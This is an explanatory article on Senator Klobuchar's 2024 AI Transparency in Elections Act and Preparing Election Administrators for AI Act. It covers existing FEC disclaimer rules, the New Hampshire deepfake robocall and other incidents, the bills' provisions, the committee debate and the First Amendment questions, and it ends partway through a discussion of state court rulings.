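# The AI Transparency in Elections Act and the Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act of 2024

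## Election advertising law and AI before March 2024

In March 2024 Amy Klobuchar, a Democratic senator from Minnesota, introduced two bills about artificial intelligence in United States elections. The AI Transparency in Elections Act (S. 3875, "the disclaimer bill") would have required political ads made substantially with AI to carry a notice saying so. The Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act (S. 3897, "the guidance bill") would have required the Election Assistance Commission (EAC), a small federal agency, to write voluntary guidelines on AI for the state and local offices that run elections. Lisa Murkowski, a Republican from Alaska, co-sponsored the first bill, and Susan Collins, a Republican from Maine, co-sponsored the second. A Senate committee approved both in May 2024, but neither became law.

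### Existing rules for political ads

The disclaimer bill would have amended the Federal Election Campaign Act, the 1971 law on money and advertising in federal elections. That law already requires disclaimers, which are statements in an ad that tell the audience something about it. The regulation *Communications; advertising; disclaimers* (eCFR) covers all public advertising by political committees, which are registered organizations, including candidates' campaigns, that raise and spend money on elections. Anyone else needs a disclaimer only if the ad expressly calls for a candidate's election or defeat, asks for contributions, or is an "electioneering communication", roughly a broadcast ad that names a federal candidate shortly before an election.

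The required wording mostly identifies who paid for the ad. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) gives the example "Paid for by the Sam Jones for Congress Committee" in its guide *Advertising and disclaimers*. An outside group must give its full name and a way to reach it, and state that no candidate authorized the ad. On television, the written notice must stay on screen for at least four seconds and fill at least four percent of the picture's height. Under the "stand by your ad" rule, radio and television ads must also include a spoken statement, in which the candidate approves the message or a representative of the outside group says the group is responsible for it. Internet ads need a payment notice but no spoken statement, as the FEC reminded campaign treasurers in *Special rules for television and radio ads* (2026).

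These disclaimer rules require an ad to identify its speaker but do not address how its images were made. A campaign could fill a thirty-second ad with invented footage of its opponent and meet every disclaimer rule by naming itself at the end.

The FEC enforces these rules, and its structure makes it slow to extend them. The president appoints its six commissioners, and the Senate confirms them. According to the agency's page *Leadership and structure*, no more than three may belong to one party, and any official action takes four votes. With three Democrats and three Republicans in office, the commission can act only if at least one commissioner votes with the other party. Garrett (2025) notes in *Federal Election Commission*, a briefing for Congress, that the four-vote rule covers enforcement decisions, advisory opinions and new regulations, and that four votes can be hard to get even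 when every seat is full.

The FEC began losing commissioners in January 2025. Resignations and President Trump's disputed removal of a Democratic commissioner left it with fewer than four members at the end of April, and by October only two remained, both Democrats. Without four members the commission cannot issue rules or enforce the law, though the law stays in force and the Justice Department can still prosecute crimes under it. CBS News, in *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law* (2026), reported that the commission still lacked four members before the 2026 midterms. On December 1, 2026, the Senate Rules Committee sent two Republican nominees to the full Senate. By then, according to Greenwood (2026), in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*, the backlog had passed 300 cases, nearly a third of them close to the five-year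 limit for bringing them. If the disclaimer bill had become law, the FEC would have been unable to carry out its civil enforcement throughout the midterm campaign.

### The incidents of 2023 and January 2024

On April 25, 2023, the day President Biden announced his reelection campaign, the Republican National Committee released a video imagining his second term. It used AI-generated images of an attack on Taiwan, shuttered banks and soldiers on the streets of San Francisco. The committee disclosed the use of AI in small type in the corner of the screen, though no law required it to. Klobuchar later sought to make a similar disclosure mandatory.

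In June 2023, the presidential campaign of Florida governor Ron DeSantis circulated AI-generated pictures of Donald Trump hugging Anthony Fauci, the infectious disease official whom many Republican voters blamed for pandemic restrictions. The campaign did not disclose that the pictures were fake. Senator Amy Klobuchar still cited them as an example of deceptive AI at the Senate Rules Committee's May 2024 meeting, as Roll Call reported in *Senate Rules advances three AI election bills*.

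Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary on January 23, 2024, thousands of voters received a robocall in what sounded like Biden's voice. According to a transcript published by the League of Women Voters, the voice called Republican tactics "a bunch of malarkey" and urged people to "save your vote for the November election". People who vote in a primary can still vote in November. The call also gave out the personal phone number of a prominent local Democrat.

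Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for Biden's primary challenger Dean Phillips, arranged the call. The Phillips campaign denied any part in it. Kramer paid a New Orleans magician $150 to make the recording. He has never denied arranging the call, and says he meant to warn the country about AI.

New Hampshire's attorney general announced charges against Steven Kramer of felony voter suppression and misdemeanor impersonation of a candidate (New Hampshire Department of Justice, *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls*, 2024). A jury acquitted him on all 22 counts in June 2025 (New England Public Media, *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*, 2025). He had argued that the suppression law did not apply because the primary was a meaningless straw poll, since New Hampshire held it in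 defiance of the national Democratic Party and Biden was not on the ballot.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and broadcast companies, fined Kramer $6 million in its *Forfeiture Order* (2024) for violating the Truth in Caller ID Act, a law against faking the number a call comes from. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. The League of Women Voters and three voters also sued Kramer. When he did not appear in court, a federal judge ordered him to pay each voter $7,500 and barred him from repeating the conduct nationwide. Kramer said in the Associated Press's *Political Consultant Defies Court Order in Lawsuit Over AI Robocalls* that he would not pay the $22,500, and he has refused to pay the FCC as well. The FCC fine has since become harder to collect. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in a case about AT&T that the FCC may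 impose such fines, but that a party must have the option of a jury trial before the government can collect. Morgan Lewis expects the ruling to shift more of the work to the Justice Department, according to its *Supreme Court Decision Elevates DOJ's Role in Future FCC Enforcement Actions* (2026). If Kramer keeps refusing to pay, he could presumably ask for another jury trial.

Existing law did reach this deepfake (an AI-made or AI-altered image, recording or video that realistically shows someone saying or doing what they did not), but only after the primary was over, and through caller ID, telephone marketing, voting rights and state election statutes. Nobody used the Federal Election Campaign Act.

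### Two earlier bills and the route through the Senate

It was disputed whether the Federal Election Campaign Act already covered deepfakes. The act forbids candidates from fraudulently misrepresenting themselves as speaking for another candidate in a way that damages that candidate, and reformers asked the FEC to declare that this ban covered AI fakes. In the summer of 2023 the commissioners deadlocked, then agreed to take public comments. Even if the FEC had granted the request, the ban would not have covered outside groups or independent consultants, because it applies only to candidates and their campaigns.

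The disclaimer bill was Klobuchar's third on AI in politics, according to the law firm Akin's *House/Senate Lawmakers Introduce Standalone Bills* (2024). The first, the REAL Political Advertisements Act (S. 1596) of May 2023, would have required a disclaimer on political ads containing AI-generated images or video. Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, led the House version. In September 2023, Klobuchar and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act (S. 2770, the deepfake ban), which would have prohibited materially deceptive AI-made media about federal candidates, with exceptions for parody and satire.

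A labelling law would have let the DeSantis campaign keep showing its image of Trump in Fauci's arms as long as it told viewers that AI had made it. The ban would have prohibited the image even with a label, and Klobuchar named it as one the ban was meant to stop. A disclaimer rule would have had little effect on the Republican National Committee's video, which was already labelled. Courts also treat bans and disclosure rules differently. A prohibition on political speech faces the strictest test in First Amendment law, while the Supreme Court has repeatedly upheld rules that make political advertisers disclose who they are. It was, and still is, unclear whether the Court would also uphold rules that require them to disclose their use of AI.

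Election bills in the Senate go to the Committee on Rules and Administration, which Klobuchar chaired during the 118th Congress (January 2023 to January 2025). To advance a bill, the chair schedules a markup, a meeting where members amend the text and vote on it. Sponsors often bring a substitute amendment, which replaces the whole text but keeps the bill's number. If a majority of the committee approves the bill, it goes onto the Senate calendar, a list of measures that the full chamber may take up but does not have to. Many bills go no further.

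The quickest way to pass a bill on the Senate calendar is by unanimous consent. The sponsor asks the Senate to pass it without a recorded vote, and if no senator objects, it passes within moments. If even one senator objects, the majority leader has to set aside floor time, and sixty of the hundred senators have to vote to end debate before a simple majority can pass the bill. Democrats and their allies held 51 seats in that Congress, so a contested bill needed the votes of at least nine Republicans, along with days of floor time that the leader might prefer to use for nominations or budgets. The Republican-controlled House would then have had to pass the same text, and the president would have had to sign it. A bill that is unfinished when a Congress ends expires, and a sponsor who wants to try again must reintroduce it.

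### The hearing of September 27, 2023

Two weeks after introducing the deepfake ban, Klobuchar called five witnesses before the Rules Committee. *AI and the Future of Our Elections* (Senate Committee on Rules and Administration, 2023), the hearing transcript, lists Steve Simon, Minnesota's secretary of state; Trevor Potter, a former Republican chairman of the FEC who now heads the Campaign Legal Center; Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights; Neil Chilson, a technology policy researcher at Utah State University; and Ari Cohn, a free speech lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom. Deb Fischer of Nebraska, the committee's senior Republican, introduced Chilson and Cohn.

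Klobuchar asked all five whether AI posed at least some risk of deceiving voters, and whether there should be guardrails against it. Everyone nodded to both questions, which committed them to little. Cohn, the firmest opponent of new rules, made more telling concessions on specific points. He thought the government's interest was strongest against lies about where, when and how to vote. Pressed by Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, he also agreed in principle that the law might cover a highly realistic fake of a candidate saying something she never said, but he doubted that anyone could draft a statute narrow enough to survive in court.

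The witnesses and senators disagreed about how much harm deepfakes do. Cohn cited research in which political deepfakes were no more credible than media manipulated by older means. Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, answered with a study in which 85 percent of viewers found deepfakes credible, and Wiley with one in which between a third and a half of some 2,500 people thought they were real. These findings are compatible, because deepfakes and crudely spliced videos may both fool many people. If so, the evidence supports Chilson's suggestion that Congress should regulate deceptive content whatever tool produced it, and gives little support to the view that there is no problem to regulate.

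Potter wanted a wider ban on fraudulent misrepresentation, a new prohibition on AI fakes, and disclosure when AI had "materially altered or falsified" an ad. The word "materially" mattered because AI also makes minor alterations to ordinary ads, as Chilson explained to the senators. Cameras use AI to find faces and keep them in focus, editing software uses it to transcribe speech, join clips and remove blemishes, and every photograph from a new iPhone is partly made by AI. A rule requiring a label on any ad with AI-generated content could therefore cover nearly all ads, and a cautious campaign lawyer would label everything to be safe. Cohn said, "If everything has a disclosure, nothing has a disclosure." Viewers would learn to ignore the notice, and a deceptive ad would look no more suspicious than an honest one.

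Klobuchar told Cohn that she appreciated his comments and that the committee might need to look carefully at which ads a disclaimer should cover. In closing, she called this the most "eye opening" part of the hearing for her. The disclaimer bill she introduced five months later did not cover minor edits.

### What the Election Assistance Commission had already done

Simon had also said at the hearing that chatbots gave wrong answers about Minnesota's voting rules and that AI could make false voting instructions far more convincing. He recalled a leaflet from decades earlier that told people in one neighborhood to vote on Tuesday or Wednesday depending on their surname. Labels on campaign ads would not address either problem. State and local officials handle such problems, and the EAC is the federal body that helps them.

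Congress created the Election Assistance Commission (EAC) in the Help America Vote Act of 2002, after the disputed presidential count in Florida. Lawmakers disagreed over whether a federal agency should be able to compel states to act or only support them. The Congressional Research Service (2026) describes the result as a compromise that created a new agency to play a supporting role, with little power to make rules. The EAC has four seats, two for each party, and does not run elections. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Election Assistance Commission (EAC)*, it distributes grants, tests and certifies voting systems against voluntary guidelines, does research, and shares good practice.

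The EAC had acted within those limits before Congress did. In August 2023 it announced an AI toolkit for election officials in its newsletter, while acknowledging that the technology's impact was "yet to be seen". On February 14, 2024, three weeks after the New Hampshire primary, the commissioners voted unanimously to let states spend federal election security grants on countering AI-generated disinformation. According to Mellerio's *U.S. Election Assistance Commission expands use of election security funds*, written for county governments, the decision allowed spending on voter education and on publicizing accurate information about voting procedures, laws and equipment. The vote added no money to the grants, and because the money traditionally goes to the states, a county that wanted some of it would generally have to go through its state's chief election official.

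## What the two bills would have required

Klobuchar and Murkowski introduced the disclaimer bill on March 6, 2024, six weeks after the New Hampshire primary. In her office's announcement, *Murkowski, Klobuchar Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Require Transparency in Political Ads* (2024), Murkowski called the bill "pretty simple" and said it would apply only "when political ads use AI in a significant way". Klobuchar wanted it alongside the deepfake ban so that voters of either party would know which ads used AI.

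The AI Transparency in Elections Act would have added a subsection to the part of the Federal Election Campaign Act that requires "paid for by" notices. The U.S. Senate's *AI Transparency in Elections Act of 2024* (2024) contains both the text as introduced and the amended version that the Rules Committee approved on May 15. Only one sentence differs between them, which sets out whose paid ads need a label.

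### Which ads the disclaimer bill covered

The bill's term for the ads it reaches is "covered communication". An ad could qualify in almost any medium, including television, radio, newspapers, billboards, mailings, phone banks and the internet. It also had to do at least one of these things:

- expressly call for or against a candidate's nomination or election;
- refer to a candidate at any time from 120 days before a primary, caucus or nominating convention until the general election;
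- ask for contributions to a candidate, a political committee, or anyone else who pays for ads of the kinds just listed.

A candidate's voice or likeness would have counted as a reference, so the bill could have covered an ad that never mentioned a name. "Candidate" means a candidate for federal office, as it does throughout the act, so an ad about a governor's race would not have needed a federal AI label.

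The 120-day rule covers a much longer period than the existing rule for broadcast electioneering communications. In the 2024 presidential race, the period would have begun in September 2023, 120 days before Iowa's January caucuses, and lasted more than thirteen months. The text refers only to "a primary election", so it is unclear whether an early contest in one state would start the period for ads in other states.

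Even so, the Republican National Committee's April 2023 video and the DeSantis campaign's June 2023 pictures came so early that either would have needed a label only if it expressly urged people to vote for or against someone, or asked for money. The bill would have covered the New Hampshire robocall because the call used Biden's voice just before a primary.

### What counts as "substantially generated"

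A covered ad would have needed a label if it contained an image, audio or video "created or materially altered" with generative AI. The bill defines generative AI as technology that uses machine learning to generate text, images, audio, video or other media, but AI-generated text alone would not have required a label. A campaign could have had a chatbot write an entire fundraising letter, or the script of a television ad, without disclosing it. If the campaign then used a synthetic voice to read the script, the ad would have needed a label.

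An ad edited with AI is exempt if the AI made only minor changes, such as cosmetic adjustments, color editing, cropping or resizing, and the result does not give a reasonable person a "fundamentally different understanding" from the one they would get from the unaltered version. Cropping a photograph is a minor change, but an ad could lose the exemption if the crop removes the person a candidate is arguing with, because viewers may come away with a different idea of what happened.

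This addressed Chilson and Cohn's warning at the September 2023 hearing that nearly every ad would need a label. In a Campaign Legal Center letter (2024), Trevor Potter, who had testified at the same hearing, interpreted the bill as exempting ads that used AI solely for things like resizing and color editing. Klobuchar said on the Senate floor in July 2024 that the bill was "not about changing a hair color" (Congressional Record).

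However, the exemption does not depend on whether an ad is deceptive. If a campaign used AI to make a picture of a wheat field instead of buying a photograph, the ad would have needed a label, even though the picture would mislead nobody about anything that matters. The deepfake ban would not have prohibited that ad. The transparency bill would have required no notice if a human impressionist imitated a candidate's voice or an editor spliced two sentences together by hand.

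### What the label had to look like

The ad must state, in a "clear and conspicuous manner", that it contains AI-generated material. Since people could argue about what is conspicuous, the bill adds a safe harbor, a set of specifications for each ad format that guarantee compliance for anyone who follows them.

For an image, the notice must say that AI created or materially altered the communication. Its letters must be at least as large as most of the other text in the ad, or otherwise large enough to read clearly. The notice must also meet the existing rules for printed disclaimers, which the FEC summarizes as requiring a box set apart from the rest of the ad and reasonable contrast between the lettering and its background. The advertiser must attach the notice permanently so that copies of the image still carry it.

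Audio must begin or end with a clearly audible spoken statement, at least four seconds long, that the named payer "used artificial intelligence to generate the contents of this communication". A video with sound must show the written notice for its whole length and include the spoken one at the beginning or end. By comparison, the written payment notice on a television ad needs to stay on screen for only four seconds.

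The specifications give no instructions for a video without sound. They also make no allowance for very small online ads, although the FEC already lets an advertiser shorten the payment notice and link to the rest when the full version would fill more than a quarter of the space. The wording for audio could also be misleading. If an ad contains one AI-generated image and is otherwise ordinary footage, a voice announcing that the sponsor used AI "to generate the contents" suggests that all of it is artificial. An advertiser could have chosen more accurate words, but would then have lost the certainty of the safe harbor.

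### A 30-second ad and a 10-second ad

In a hypothetical case, an outside group called Lakeshore Action pays to run a 30-second video on a streaming site in September of an election year. The video combines real footage of a Senate candidate with a clone of her voice promising to cut Social Security, a promise she never made.

The video needs a label because Lakeshore Action paid for it, it runs on a digital medium, it uses the candidate's likeness before the general election, and it contains audio that AI created. The group chooses to follow the safe harbor. A boxed notice stays on screen for all 30 seconds, stating that AI created or materially altered the communication. At the end a voice says, "Lakeshore Action used artificial intelligence to generate the contents of this communication." The spoken statement takes four seconds, which leaves 26 for the message.

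If the group cuts the video to 10 seconds, the written notice again stays up throughout, but the spoken one still needs four seconds, or 40 percent of the ad. In practice it would probably take slightly longer, because its twelve words last nearly five seconds at an ordinary 150 words a minute. A group with a longer name would need more time.

Television ads would have had less time for their message, because the existing "stand by your ad" rule also requires a representative to say that "Lakeshore Action is responsible for the content of this advertising", which takes about four more seconds. A 10-second television ad would have had only a second or two free of spoken disclaimers, so the bill would have made very short AI-generated television ads nearly useless. Opponents emphasized this kind of burden.

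A third ad from the same group is a still photograph of the candidate at a real rally. The designer used an AI tool to brighten the colors and trim the edges. Viewers understand the scene just as they would from the original, so the photograph needs the usual payment notice but no AI label. It would have needed an AI label if the designer had used the tool to erase half the crowd and make the rally look like a failure.

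### How the FEC would have enforced it

The ordinary process for enforcing the Federal Election Campaign Act, described in the U.S. Code's *Enforcement* section, is slow. Someone files a sworn complaint, the FEC notifies the accused within five days, and the accused has 15 days to answer. Four commissioners must then vote that there is reason to believe a violation occurred. After an investigation and an exchange of briefs, four commissioners must also find probable cause in a second vote. The FEC must then usually spend at least 30 days trying to negotiate a settlement before it can sue.

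The FEC can use a faster process against committees that file their financial reports late or not at all. It can skip the probable cause and settlement stages and impose a fine from a published schedule. The accused can respond before the FEC decides, and can ask a federal court to review the fine afterwards. The disclaimer bill would have extended this process to missing AI labels. The FEC would have set fines of up to $50,000 per communication, based on the advertiser's previous violations, how widely the ad had spread, and any other factors it thought appropriate.

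The $50,000 ceiling is high compared with fines under the existing program. The median fine for reports due between 2000 and 2022 was about $834, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Election Commission Administrative Fine Program* (2023), and about a quarter of the closed cases ended with the fine unpaid. But $50,000 is a small expense for a large campaign, equal to 5 percent of a million-dollar ad purchase. The FEC could still have chosen the ordinary process, which allows a penalty as large as the spending involved in the violation, or twice that if the violation was knowing and willful.

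These cases also seem poorly suited to a fast process. A clerk can tell from a calendar whether a report arrived on time, but deciding whether AI made an image, and whether the change would alter a reasonable person's understanding of it, may take experts and much argument. The fast route still needs four votes, so it would not have helped a commission that was deadlocked or short of members.

Another provision was meant to save time. An advertiser who did not answer the FEC's notice by the deadline would have been treated as admitting the facts in the complaint, such as that the voice in the ad was a clone. The commissioners would still have had to decide whether those facts broke the law.

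The bill would also have let a complainant sue the FEC over its inaction after 45 days instead of 120, in the federal district court in Washington. If the judge found the inaction unlawful, the FEC would have had 30 days to correct it. The complainant could have sued the advertiser directly only if the FEC failed to do so.

Even the shorter wait of 45 days would have done little about an ad released late in a campaign. Anyone who complained after about September 21, 2024, could not have gone to court before the election on November 5. The provision might have mattered more when the FEC lacked a quorum. A commission that cannot act within 45 days presumably cannot obey a court order within 30 days either, and a private lawsuit would then have been the main civil remedy left.

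In the New Hampshire case, the bill would have added little punishment. Kramer would have had to include a spoken notice in his own name, which would have ruined the deception, and he could have faced a fast-track fine for leaving it out. If the FEC had treated the thousands of calls as one communication, it could have fined him at most $50,000 through that process, compared with the FCC's $6 million fine.

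### Timing and the FEC's new rules

The requirement would have applied to every covered ad from the day after the bill became law. The FEC would have had 90 days to write regulations, in consultation with the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops technical standards. The regulations would have had to include criteria for deciding when AI had substantially generated content, and requirements for the wording of the notice.

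But advertisers would have had to comply even if the FEC had not finished its regulations. If the bill had become law at the end of July 2024, the regulations would have been due about a week before the election, and campaigns would have had to interpret "materially altered" for themselves for those three months. The safe harbor would have specified how to label an ad, but not which ads needed a label. A cautious lawyer would probably have recommended a label in any doubtful case.

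The FEC would also have had to report to Congress on compliance within two years and "biannually" after that. The word strictly means twice a year, though the drafters may have intended every two years. A severability clause would have kept the rest of the bill in force if a court struck down one part. The new fines would have had no end date, whereas the existing fines for late reports expire at the end of 2033 under *Public Law 118-26* (2023).

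### The change the committee made

As introduced, the AI Transparency in Elections Act would have required a label on any covered communication that contained substantially AI-generated material. It did not limit this requirement to paid communications. A voter who posted an AI picture of a senator with the words "vote her out" might have had to label it, or at least worried about having to, because the definition of a covered communication included the internet and express calls to vote against a candidate.

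Klobuchar's substitute, the U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2024), imposes the duty when "a person makes a disbursement", or payment, to finance the communication. The phrase comes from existing disclaimer law, where the U.S. Code's *Voting and Elections* title uses nearly the same words for "paid for by" notices. Under the amended version, the voter with the free post would have had no duty. The amendment would also have made it easier to say who is at fault when a label is missing, since the duty begins with the person who pays for the ad.

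The text does not make clear whether a campaign would be financing a communication if an employee made a deepfake during working hours and posted it on the campaign's own account at no charge. Nobody would have bought advertising space, but the campaign would have paid the employee's salary and perhaps for a subscription to an AI service. The FEC would probably have had to decide whether that counted. This matters because a deepfake can reach millions of people without anyone buying an ad.

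Joseph Morelle, a New York Democrat, introduced a House version, H.R. 8668, on June 7, 2024. POPVOX's *AI Transparency in Elections Act of 2024* (2024) gives it an official title identical to the Senate bill's, and LegiScan's *US HB8668* (2024) lists the two bills as the same. LegiScan lists two Democratic sponsors for the House bill, which, unlike the Senate bill, had no Republican sponsor.

### The guidance bill

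Senators Amy Klobuchar and Susan Collins introduced the guidance bill on March 11, 2024, five days after the disclaimer bill. After the New Hampshire robocall, they had already asked the EAC in a letter to act against AI-generated disinformation, and Klobuchar's office linked that letter to the commission's February vote on security grants. Klobuchar said election officials now needed "comprehensive guidelines". Collins said the guidelines would help officials prepare for the risks of AI and deal with them more quickly.

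The bill is much shorter than the disclaimer bill, and it imposes duties only on the EAC. Under the U.S. Senate's *Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act* (2024), the commission would have had 60 days from enactment to consult NIST and produce a report containing voluntary guidelines. It would have sent the report to Congress and to state and local election offices, and published it. The guidelines had to address four subjects:

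- the risks and benefits of using AI to carry out the work of running elections;
- the cybersecurity risks that AI creates for that work;
- how AI-generated information can affect the sharing of accurate election information, and how election offices should respond;
- how AI-generated information can affect the spread of disinformation that undermines public trust in elections.

The list covers both AI that an election office might use and AI that others might use against it. The bill does not define artificial intelligence, so the EAC could have written about chatbots that answer voters' questions as well as older software, such as programs that compare signatures on mail ballots. The third subject includes the wrong chatbot answers that Simon complained about at the hearing.

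No state or county would have had to follow the guidelines. The bill set no penalties and did not require offices to report whether they had read them. This fits the EAC's advisory role and probably made the bill more acceptable to senators who dislike federal control of elections. It also limits how much the guidelines could be expected to achieve, since the offices with the least time and expertise are the most likely to leave them unread.

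The text provides no money either. The EAC would have had to pay for the report from its existing budget, and a county that wanted to train its staff or buy better security would have had to find the funds elsewhere. Sixty days is a short time to write national guidance on a new technology, but the deadline had to be short for the guidelines to be useful in 2024. If the president had signed the bill after September 6, the deadline would have fallen after election day.

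The committee's substitute kept all of this and added a study. By November 5, 2025, a year after the general election, the EAC would have had to report on how people used AI in the 2024 federal elections and what effects it had, including how AI-generated information was shared and how election offices used the technology. The EAC would then have reviewed the guidelines and updated them where appropriate. Silvan, Mellerio and Dowdall (2024), in *Senate Rules Committee considers elections and AI legislation*, credit the study to an amendment by Laphonza Butler, a California Democrat. Klobuchar's substitute, the U.S. Senate's *Amendment In the Nature of a Substitute*, already contains the study, so she had probably added Butler's proposal to it.

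The study would have filled a gap evident at the 2023 hearing, where senators and witnesses relied on a few experiments with viewers to argue about the harm of deepfakes, and nobody had a systematic account of what happened in a real American election. Klobuchar and Collins tried again in the next Congress with the U.S. Senate's *Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act* (2025), which kept the study and moved its deadline to July 31, 2026.

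Chrissy Houlahan, a Pennsylvania Democrat, introduced the House version, H.R. 8353, on May 10, 2024 with six colleagues, including the Republicans Brian Fitzpatrick and Doug Lamborn. The U.S. House's *Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act* (2024) matches the Senate bill as introduced, so it lacks the study that the Senate committee added on May 15. The two chambers would have had to settle that difference before sending a bill to the president.

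## The May 2024 committee vote and the arguments on each side

The Senate Rules Committee voted on both bills and the deepfake ban on May 15, 2024. According to Roll Call, it approved the guidance bill 11-0, while the disclaimer bill and the ban each passed 9-2 on party lines. Deb Fischer, the committee's senior Republican, was one of only two Republicans who voted on the disclaimer bill, and Roll Call does not name the other. Mitch McConnell, then the Senate Republican leader, submitted a written statement against the disclaimer bill and the ban, but that does not show that he voted.

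The vote split along party lines, although the bills had Republican cosponsors. Murkowski, Collins and Hawley did not sit on the Rules Committee and could not vote there.

### The case for the bills

Democrats on the committee talked mostly about foreign interference and public trust. Mark Warner of Virginia, who chaired the Intelligence Committee, feared that the country might be "less protected than we were in 2020", Feiner reported in The Verge. He said that interference had become cheap and that Americans were more willing to believe outrageous theories. Majority Leader Chuck Schumer warned that if deepfakes were everywhere, people would stop believing election results. These worries support the guidance bill better than the disclaimer bill, since a foreign intelligence service would be very unlikely to label its own fakes.

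Issue One (2024), a nonprofit that works on political reform, sent the committee a letter with more than 50 signatures supporting all three bills. The signers included the secretaries of state of Arizona, Maine, Michigan and Rhode Island, county clerks from several states, and former chairs of both national parties, Donna Brazile and Michael Steele. They argued that synthetic media was becoming harder for both people and software to detect. They also warned that AI could automate the harassment of election workers and write malware to attack election systems. They called the bills a necessary step but also wanted steady federal grants for election security, which the guidance bill did not provide.

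Trevor Potter made the fullest case for labels in his letter for the Campaign Legal Center. He argued that voters who knew an ad contained AI-generated content could view it with "appropriate skepticism". He thought the three bills complemented each other because labels would cover the growing political use of AI, the ban would cover its most dangerous uses, and the guidelines would help the officials who had to respond. He also cited a University of Maryland survey in which 83 percent of registered voters supported clear labels on deepfakes and 84 percent supported banning them from political ads. The label question was about deepfakes, so it is weaker evidence of support for labels on harmless AI pictures, which the disclaimer bill would also have covered.

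The Software & Information Industry Association, a software trade group with nearly 400 members, also endorsed the disclaimer bill, along with the guidance bill, in *Rules Committee Markup of S.2770, S.3875, and S.3897* (2024), but asked the committee to reject the deepfake ban. It feared that politicians would use the ban against accurate content they disliked, and that platforms could become liable for what their users posted. The group thought that existing law on fraudulent misrepresentation already covered deepfakes, and that the FEC could clarify this if there was any doubt. The labeling requirement placed little burden on its members, because the amended disclaimer bill made whoever paid for the ad responsible for labeling it.

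### The case against them

Fischer voted for the guidance bill because she wanted to learn how AI could help election workers. She called the other two bills "over-inclusive" and said they went well beyond deepfakes to cover speech that the law had never regulated. She also wanted to leave the subject to the states.

Her objection about unregulated speech applies most clearly to the deepfake ban, which would have covered unpaid posts. Klobuchar's amendment had limited the disclaimer bill to paid communications, but the bill would still have covered some ads for the first time. For example, if an advocacy group buys an online ad criticizing a senator's record three months before a primary, without asking anyone to vote against the senator, current law does not require the group to say who paid for it. The bill would have required the group to disclose AI-generated images in that ad. The argument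 for leaving the matter to the states is weaker, because the disclaimer bill dealt only with ads about federal candidates, which Congress has regulated for half a century.

McConnell (2024) raised a different objection in *McConnell Opening Remarks At Rules Committee Markup On A.I. In Political Speech*. He argued that political disclaimers had only ever shown voters who was paying for or endorsing an ad, and that Congress had never used them to regulate content. He also complained that Congress had not agreed on a definition of AI. The disclaimer bill did define generative AI, but McConnell had more reason to worry about its exemption for minor edits, which depends on what a "reasonable person" would understand from an altered picture. He doubted that senators could agree on which of a dozen political ads were intentionally misleading. The bill did not require that judgment, but it did require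 deciding whether an edit had fundamentally changed an ad's meaning, and rival campaigns would probably disagree about that as well.

The most detailed criticism came from Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group. Czerniawski and Blackburn (2024), in *Testimony*, urged the committee to stop all three bills, which they called "a solution in search of a problem". Their main complaint about the disclaimer bill was that it would take up airtime. They wrote that some ads last only 10 seconds and that the various disclaimers could take as long as the message. That would have been true of very short television ads with the "stand by your ad" statement, but less true of other video. They expected the burden to fall hardest on challengers with little money.

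They also objected that the bill covered issue ads that merely mention or depict a candidate, and that the FEC had expertise in election law, not technology. The agency was already defending eight lawsuits over delays, and they thought letting complainants sue sooner would push AI complaints ahead of more serious cases. They said that an advertiser who answered the FEC late would automatically admit wrongdoing, but the provision treated silence as admitting only the facts, not a violation. Still, a small group with no lawyer could easily miss a 15-day deadline, so their complaint about fairness has some merit.

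Czerniawski and Blackburn thought existing institutions were handling the problem. Authorities had identified the source of the New Hampshire robocall within three weeks, and the FCC had ruled in the same period that robocall law covered AI voices. Google, Meta and Microsoft had announced their own disclosure rules for political ads. Three weeks was fast for a government investigation, but the primary was over by then. The companies' rules also do not apply to mailings or phone calls.

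Critics of the guidance bill argued that the EAC was already doing the work, citing its 2023 toolkit and the guide to AI and cybersecurity it published in April 2024. They also feared that officials would come to treat voluntary guidelines as compulsory, as they believed the Biden administration had done with AI companies' voluntary commitments. Parts of the guidelines would duplicate the EAC's existing work, but the study of AI in the 2024 elections, which the committee added on the day of the vote, would not.

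### Is an AI label like a "paid for by" notice?

The main constitutional question about the disclaimer bill also concerns McConnell's distinction between identifying a speaker and describing an ad's content. The First Amendment generally prevents the government from forcing people to say things, even true things, but campaign disclaimers are an exception. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court let corporations spend freely on elections but upheld the disclaimer rules by eight votes to one. The majority reasoned that a disclaimer does not stop anyone from speaking, and that voters can judge a message better if they know who is behind it.

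The Court applied exacting scrutiny, which requires a disclosure rule to have a substantial relation to a sufficiently important government interest. Strict scrutiny is much harder to pass because the government must show a compelling interest and prove that no less restrictive measure would serve it.

Supporters of AI labels can argue that the same reasoning applies. The label is short and factual, it leaves the advertiser free to run the ad, and it helps voters decide how much to trust what they see. For example, it would tell them if a video of a candidate taking a bribe was made with AI.

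Opponents answer that a payment notice identifies the speaker, while an AI label comments on the message and may suggest that it is dishonest. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, makes this argument in *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems*. FIRE accepts that the government may require plain facts in commercial advertising, such as the country a piece of meat came from, but denies that this allows a general rule on disclosing AI in other speech. It argues that labels would create the false impression that honest users of AI were deceiving people, while unlabeled fakes would gain credibility because viewers would assume they were real. The Supreme Court has not settled the question, but federal judges have since ruled on several state laws.

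### The rulings on state laws

California's AB 2839 banned materially deceptive election media and exempted parody only if it carried a label. Christopher Kohls, who made a parody ad with an AI version of Kamala Harris's voice, sued along with the satire site The Babylon Bee and a third plaintiff. In its *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California agreed that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections, but found that it had not chosen the least restrictive way to do so. The court said the state could have limited the law to false statements about when, where and how to vote, or allowed only harmed candidates to sue. It also objected that the law punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped one.

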